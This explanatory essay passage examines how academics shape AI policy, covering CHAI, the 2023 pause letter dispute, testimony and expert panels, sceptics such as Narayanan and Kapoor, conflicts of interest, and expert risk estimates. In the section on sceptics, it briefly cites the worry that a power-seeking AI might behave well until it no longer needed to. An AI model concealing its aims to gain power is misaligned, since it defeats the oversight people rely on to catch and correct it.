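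The toy's reply breaks no safety rule, and its designer may have been happy with it. But it doesn't comfort an upset child, and an adult who thinks the toy is helping may not step in. Better training might improve the reply. The researchers also want clearer regulation, and labels that help parents decide whether to buy the toy.

The two camps disagree about how their work fits together. In autumn 2022 CHAI held a workshop where 51 people discussed how to build provably safe systems, and a sister workshop dealt with ethical design. In CHAI's report, Russell and his staff treat the two subjects as complementary, with ethical work determining what a system should do and technical work making it possible to build one that does it.

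Many sociotechnical researchers reject that division of labour. They point out that engineers routinely settle ethical questions, for instance when they choose whose ratings will train a chatbot. In a medical setting, an assistance game with one person and one robot leaves out the nurse, the patient's family and the insurer. Alignment researchers reply that even the best principles are useless if nobody can make a system follow them. Both points are right, and neither is a reason to stop the other side's work.

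A dispute largely about which AI harms should get attention and money became public in March 2023. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, and signed by Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. They agreed with some of its proposals, including ways of marking AI-generated content.

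### How professors reach governments

The most formal route is testimony. A witness at a congressional hearing submits a public written statement and answers questions on the record. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University centre, testified in July 2026 at a Senate hearing on AI and communications networks (Ramzanali, 2026, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*). According to the U.S. House of Representatives, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas was a witness at an earlier hearing. Witnesses from universities aren't always professors or technical researchers.

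Briefings are less formal and usually leave no transcript. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed Congress in September 2026. He had left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

Governments choose the academics who sit on official panels and set the question. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the 200-page edition, which has 1,451 references and the backing of more than 30 countries and organisations, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). The report summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments, which makes it easier for people who disagree to work on it together. The people it credits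 include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who doubts that AI is heading for catastrophe.

Bengio also chaired a working group for the European code. The AI Office chose the chairs, and three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Whoever picks a panel has a lot of influence over its conclusions, even if every member is honest.

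Open letters and interviews reach far more people, but they simplify. CHAI's report lists a selection of 37 articles and interviews by or about Russell from the year to May 2023, 23 of them from the two months after the pause letter. According to one headline, he compared AI to an alien invasion.

Publicity seems to help researchers get access to policymakers. For the first half of 2023, CHAI lists meetings or talks for Russell with officials and politicians in eight countries, as well as calls with EU negotiators. On 14 April alone, he met the staff of three US senators.

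The report also shows why claims of influence need checking. It says Russell was "instrumental" in having recommender systems classed as high-risk in the AI Act, which was then still a draft. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did include the largest platforms' recommender systems, but the final law left them off the high-risk list. The report also says the US Supreme Court "ultimately agreed" with a position that a CHAI scientist had supported in a brief, but the court sent that case back without deciding the question.

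### Academics who doubt the catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan, who directs the Princeton centre, and Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, a "normal" technology that changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They distinguish between what AI can do in a test and how it is used in the world. A hospital, for example, has to buy a system, check it, retrain its staff and work out who is liable, and each step takes time. They think this delay gives society a chance to notice and correct failures.

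They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that seeks power. They argue that it would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones, so dangerous tendencies would probably show up early. Researchers who worry about scheming reply that a system could behave well until it had enough power that it no longer needed to. People also don't always wait for proof of reliability, as when someone gives an AI agent full access to her email on the first day.

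The two sides also want different policies. Bengio's report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the risks are clear or wait and perhaps act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering better evidence, for example by monitoring how AI fails in everyday use. They oppose restricting who may build advanced models because, according to a summary from the Future of Privacy Forum, such limits are hard to enforce, create single points of failure and concentrate the market. If only three companies could hold the strongest models, a thief would need to break into only one of them, and most people who might have built defences would never have used a comparable model.

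Monitoring works well for failures that start small and can be corrected, which is how societies learned to make cars and medicines safer. It would not help if the first failure were too severe to recover from. The disagreement is mostly about whether such a failure is plausible, and experiments on today's models can't settle it. If the sceptics are right, serious harm from AI should keep showing up first as smaller failures of the same kind, a prediction that others can check.

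### How independent professors are

Academics often claim to be independent, and they are in the sense that a tenured professor can publish without a company's approval and publicly support a law that would cost the industry billions. But company leaders also warn about AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Academics are most useful on subjects where company leaders have a reason to stay quiet, such as flaws in their own products or whether the danger justifies giving their companies special treatment.

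Professors also have interests of their own, though these do not make their arguments wrong. Some work for AI companies or own shares in them. Yann LeCun, among the most prominent sceptics, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years while he was a professor at New York University. Hadfield's co-author helped found a company that would be regulated under regulatory markets. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, relies on two governments for much of its money.

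Other interests are easier to miss. Eder and colleagues conclude that scholars, civil society and independent experts should help determine the state of the art, and they largely belong to those groups themselves. A group of company lawyers would probably not reach the same conclusion. Reputation is also an interest, because someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, would find it embarrassing to change sides.

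Experts who agree may also be less independent than they seem. At least four people co-wrote both the Oxford memo and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper from the same initiative with authors at many institutions. In Canada, a parliamentary committee heard from Hadfield and then, a week or two later, from a witness whose organisation had published Hadfield's ideas. The second witness disclosed this, according to openparliament.ca, but not every witness would mention such a link.

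*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) has a note on its first page explaining that the work began before Rishi Bommasani of Stanford became involved in the European code and has nothing to do with it. The disclosure is specific enough for readers to judge whether they accept it, given that the paper and the code both deal with the risks of the same models.

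### Telling knowledge from opinion

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He knew as much as anyone about how neural networks read images, but much less about hospitals, where radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. The software improved, but hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly.

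The same test, how close a claim is to the speaker's own research, applies to everyone in this section. Russell draws on his own research when he explains why nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave, but he is further from it when he discusses relations with China. Narayanan has measured how AI agents fail, but his comparison of AI with electricity belongs to economic history, where a historian might notice faults that a computer scientist would miss.

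Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster need particular care. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10–20%. This is the considered judgement of someone who understands the technology, but it does not come from a dataset or tested model, and equally qualified people give figures well below 1%. A listener learns more by asking what evidence would make an expert halve their estimate than from the number alone. A committee could ask each witness to mark the claims in their written statement that rest on their own published research, which would take a few minutes.
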